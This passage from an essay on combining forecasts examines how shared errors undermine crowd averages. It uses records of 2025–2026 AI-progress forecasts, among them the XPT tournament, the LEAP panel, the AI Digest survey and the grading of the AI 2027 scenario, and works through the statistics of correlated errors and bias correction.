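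Averaging a few forecasters is better than averaging everyone when people differ a good deal in skill and have answered enough of the same questions to show it. High correlation between forecasters' errors also favours a small group, because the rest of the crowd then adds little. If five chosen economists turn out to be no better than average, their error variance is about 4% higher than the full panel's at a correlation of 0.8, but 67% higher at 0.2. Someone choosing five from a panel with low correlation therefore needs much better evidence that they are good.

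An average should include everyone when there are no useful records, or when the forecasters are about equally skilled and make different mistakes. The average of a large crowd of this kind is hard to beat, and leaving people out only loses information. The 274 bots didn't meet these conditions. A user without their scores could still have taken sensible steps before averaging, such as counting near-copies of one bot as a single forecaster and leaving out bots that ran on obsolete models.

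## When most forecasters err in the same direction: AI progress

Averaging can't remove an error that forecasters share, so if nearly all of them underestimate how fast AI will progress, their average will too. This is the best argument against relying on a pool. Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 are a good test of this argument because several large groups made them, most of the groups erred in the same direction, and many of the outcomes are now known.

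### Why a large pool can look too certain

Suppose 400 people forecast the score that the best AI model will get on some test next year. Their average is 30%, and their forecasts typically differ from it by 10 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss by about half a point, which is 10 divided by the square root of 400. But the spread of the forecasts reflects only the part of each error that the forecasters don't share. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shared part is as large as the individual part, and the average will typically miss by about 10 points, twenty times as much.

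Discussion can make a pool look even more certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and tried to persuade one another. One question asked when "advanced AI" would exist, defined as a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the standard deviation of dates fell by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament but rose by 35% among AI experts. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, though only nine AI experts answered.

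The superforecasters' estimates had converged, but nobody could tell from this whether they had become more accurate. Their stated uncertainty was a better guide, since their median 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120.

Picking a member of the pool at random wouldn't help, because that person would share the error. Looking for someone whose assumptions differ from the pool's would help only if those assumptions are better and one can find that person beforehand.

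### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

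Some of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He expected faster AI progress than most of its members did, but his forecasts for two tests of AI models were still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
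| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
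| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

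The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The LEAP experts expected faster progress than the researchers did but still underestimated it. According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, they gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2030. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

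Surveying a thousand published researchers protected the median forecast only against individual errors. Todd's explanation of his own mistakes suggests how so many people could go wrong together. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. He also tended to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as only two points, when it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone looking at the same charts could easily have made both mistakes.

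Forecasters also respond to the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates by which various people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work. In 2023 and 2024 people moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they moved them later, with Todd the only exception. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People should respond to news, but when they all respond to the same news, a pool of their forecasts contains fewer independent opinions than it has forecasters.

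The bias towards slowness did not extend to everything. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high. People who judge forecasts by the boldest public claims will see the opposite bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records 11 of the "loudest" predictions about AI. Five had settled by September 2026, and only one had come true. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including Elon Musk's prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

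Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the forecasts for the two tests and the superforecasters' revenue forecasts were clearly too low, because the outcomes passed them well before their deadlines.

### Errors in both directions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a stricter test, because its participants gave their probabilities in 2022, before ChatGPT. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the AI results that occurred.

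| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, which is hardly better. Combining the two groups' forecasts would have helped little, because both erred in the same direction.

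On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI only because they were more optimistic about technology, so looking at the AI questions alone could give the false impression that they understand it better.

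### A crowd that was nearly right

One large pool of forecasters did rather well. In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
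| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI suggests that some ignored the existing trend, while others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Either mistake would have lowered many forecasts at once.

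The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point.

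The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

The AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, so its respondents were far from representative of the public. Almost three-quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The crowd's forecast was nearly right or badly wrong depending on which group was asked, and these respondents' views probably explain much of the difference from LEAP. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, higher than most of the LEAP panel. The AI Digest's respondents had already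 forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so asking only people who expect rapid progress would not have helped.

Earlier forecasts of AI don't show a consistent bias either. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the survey after ChatGPT's release and judged the overall picture "just right". But an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

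### Following the person who saw it coming

If most pools underestimated the pace of AI progress, it might have been better to follow a forecaster who didn't. The obvious candidate is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Later readers credited it with anticipating elaborate systems built around language models, heavy investment in applications that didn't quite work, a lull in 2024, and models' difficulty in acting independently.

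People now read the essay because it held up, which is selection on the outcome. Its view was also less unusual than it seems, since Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found it about right at the time. Someone who had averaged the views of that small, well-informed circle in 2021 might have reached a similar forecast without having to single out Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo's next forecast is a fairer test because he was already known for the first one before anyone could score the second. In April 2025, he and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. It contains many predictions with numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) express the results as a pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If an improvement took sixteen months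 instead of the scenario's twelve, the pace was 75%.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row is from Todd. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and by August 2026 their group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The scenario was too fast on the whole, though too slow on revenue. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

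The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on several choices. Averaging by category gave about 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of one curve from the group's model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve in the group's original graph, which contained an error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reported the higher estimate, also dropped old predictions such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores. These included a missed prediction for SWE-bench, and leaving it out may explain part of the rise.

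The update also reports other misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The largest error was in predicting how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

The scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which can be faster than their median forecast. Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario had it arriving in 2027.

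*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) lists the AI Futures Project staff who did well and less well in the AI Digest's survey. Out of 413 ranked forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI published the results of its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

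These are good results, but the list covers only staff who agreed to be named beside their forecasts. Lifland took part anonymously because he also chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Three colleagues who discuss AI every day probably gave similar answers, so their ranks should count as closer to one success than to three.

### Why twenty questions can count as two

The ranks are based on only ten settled questions, and many tested the same thing. When models improve quickly, their scores tend to rise in mathematics, programming and computer use together. Epoch AI notes that the benchmarks in the survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who overestimates or underestimates that capability will tend to make the same mistake on every question.

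The formula for averaging forecasters with correlated errors also works for questions. Let *r* be the correlation between a forecaster's luck on any two questions. Averaging over *n* questions leaves a share *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* of the luck variance on a single question. With unrelated questions, the share would be one divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative:

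effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Questions answered | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the correlation between questions in the AI Digest's survey was 0.3 to 0.5, its ten questions provided about as much evidence as two or three unrelated ones. Fifty mostly unrelated questions are a reasonable minimum for choosing a forecaster by their record, and at these correlations no number of questions about AI in 2025 could provide that much evidence.

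Questions from different periods help much more. If 20 questions come from four unrelated periods, five from each, and the correlation within a period is 0.5, they count as 6.7 independent questions. AI progress in one year is related to progress in the next, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1.9.

Kokotajlo's record is somewhat stronger than the number of questions suggests. It covers forecasts made in 2021 as well as in 2024 and 2025. In the survey, he and his named colleagues also did particularly well on two questions where the crowd erred in opposite directions, expecting too little progress on Cybench and too much public concern about technology. Being bullish about everything would have helped only on Cybench. They were still too bullish on some questions. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress, and Vollmer did worst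 on SWE-bench, where he also expected too much.

Other lucky guesses are easier to find. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but this is only one correct forecast by one of thousands of commentators.

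### Using records from the same field

A forecaster's overall record may not show a shared error that affects only one subject. Suppose a pool gives a 70% chance to each of a set of events, half in politics and half in technology. If 60% of the political events and 80% of the technology events happen, the pool will look perfectly calibrated.

*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events with a forecast of, say, 70% happened about 70% of the time, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) likewise warns that combining results across subjects can hide large differences in calibration.

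A forecaster's record in one field may therefore be a poor guide to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen said one to two. The institute reported in July 2026 that AI had reached parity, which supports Cowen's forecast, though Good Judgment disputed the finding. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers AI close to human performance, a year after writing that it couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. Cowen's better guess is only one success, but it shows that Silver's skill with elections didn't guarantee a good forecast of AI.

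Forecasters' records on AI questions would be more relevant, but they are short, and the ranking of groups changes. Superforecasters expected the slowest progress of any group in 2022 and 2025. By spring 2026, their median date for a time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Accuracy on next year's questions is also a weak guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes this century were all close to zero.

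### Extending the trend

Trend extrapolation avoids some errors that people share, because a line through past data doesn't depend on what people find plausible. In the 2022 tournament, even the participants' median forecast was no more accurate than trend extrapolation. On Cybench, too, some of the forecasters who were wrong had ignored the trend.

The difficulty is choosing which trend to extend. Suppose that at the end of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 40%, someone wanted to forecast the best score a year later. Scores can't exceed 100%, so it makes sense to assume that the odds, rather than the score itself, will grow by the same factor again. If the forecaster starts from the 2% that models scored before o3, the odds grew about 33-fold in a year, and the forecast for the end of 2026 is 96%. If the forecaster starts from o3's 24%, the odds roughly doubled, and the forecast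 is 58%. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. Both forecasts were closer than Todd's 32%, but he had several months' less data, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that the steeper trend was the right one.

Trends also change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, with the cause still uncertain. Extrapolating from the earlier data would have underestimated this progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which also makes it harder to keep the trend up to date.

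### Mixing people with different assumptions

Forecasters share less error if they reason from different starting points. Suppose forecasters belong to two equally accurate camps, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a camp and 0.2 between camps. Averaging ten people from one camp leaves 82% of a single forecaster's error variance, while averaging five from each leaves 52%.

Combining company leaders' AI forecasts with those of superforecasters would probably have helped, since the leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred and the superforecasters predicted slower progress. The leaders' forecasts also serve a commercial purpose, so including some of them is safer than relying on them alone. Combining forecasts helps less when the groups make the same mistake, as superforecasters and experts did on both AI and climate technology in the 2022 tournament.

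Different methods can be combined in the same way, but they may also be less independent than they look. For his latest forecasts, Kokotajlo estimated when AI would replace human programmers at the leading company. He extrapolated three trends: METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up coding, and company revenue. The three estimates were nearly the same, which made him more confident. But the same person chose the settings for all three, and all three use the group's model of how computing power and research drive progress. If that model is wrong, all three estimates may be wrong. The update acknowledges that its authors could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

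### Correcting a measured bias

If a pool of forecasters has underestimated the pace of AI progress, one can adjust its next forecast to predict faster progress. The AI Futures Project makes the opposite adjustment to *AI 2027*, lengthening the remaining timetable to match the measured pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would replace the leading company's programmers in mid-2027, and at 60% it would do so in early 2028.

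Such corrections can improve forecasts only slightly, even when there is a lot of data. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that prediction markets overestimate how often people will achieve their own goals. The researchers fitted a correction to 11,435 markets that closed before 2025 and tested it on 1,297 later markets about personal goals. It improved the average Brier score of 0.141 by only 0.0021, or 1.5%. Removing a constant error of about five percentage points would have had the same effect. Most of a Brier score comes from other sources, so correcting a modest bias hardly changes it.

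Forecasts of AI progress have had larger biases, so correcting them could improve accuracy more, but there is much less evidence about how large the correction should be. A few dozen questions from 2025 and 2026 may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, and someone relying on the 2016 survey would have made no correction at all. A cautious user might apply half the measured correction and widen the range of outcomes they prepare for.

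Forecasters also correct themselves. Todd says he had fixed both of his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Someone who adjusted the superforecasters' new forecasts for their old bias could easily overshoot.
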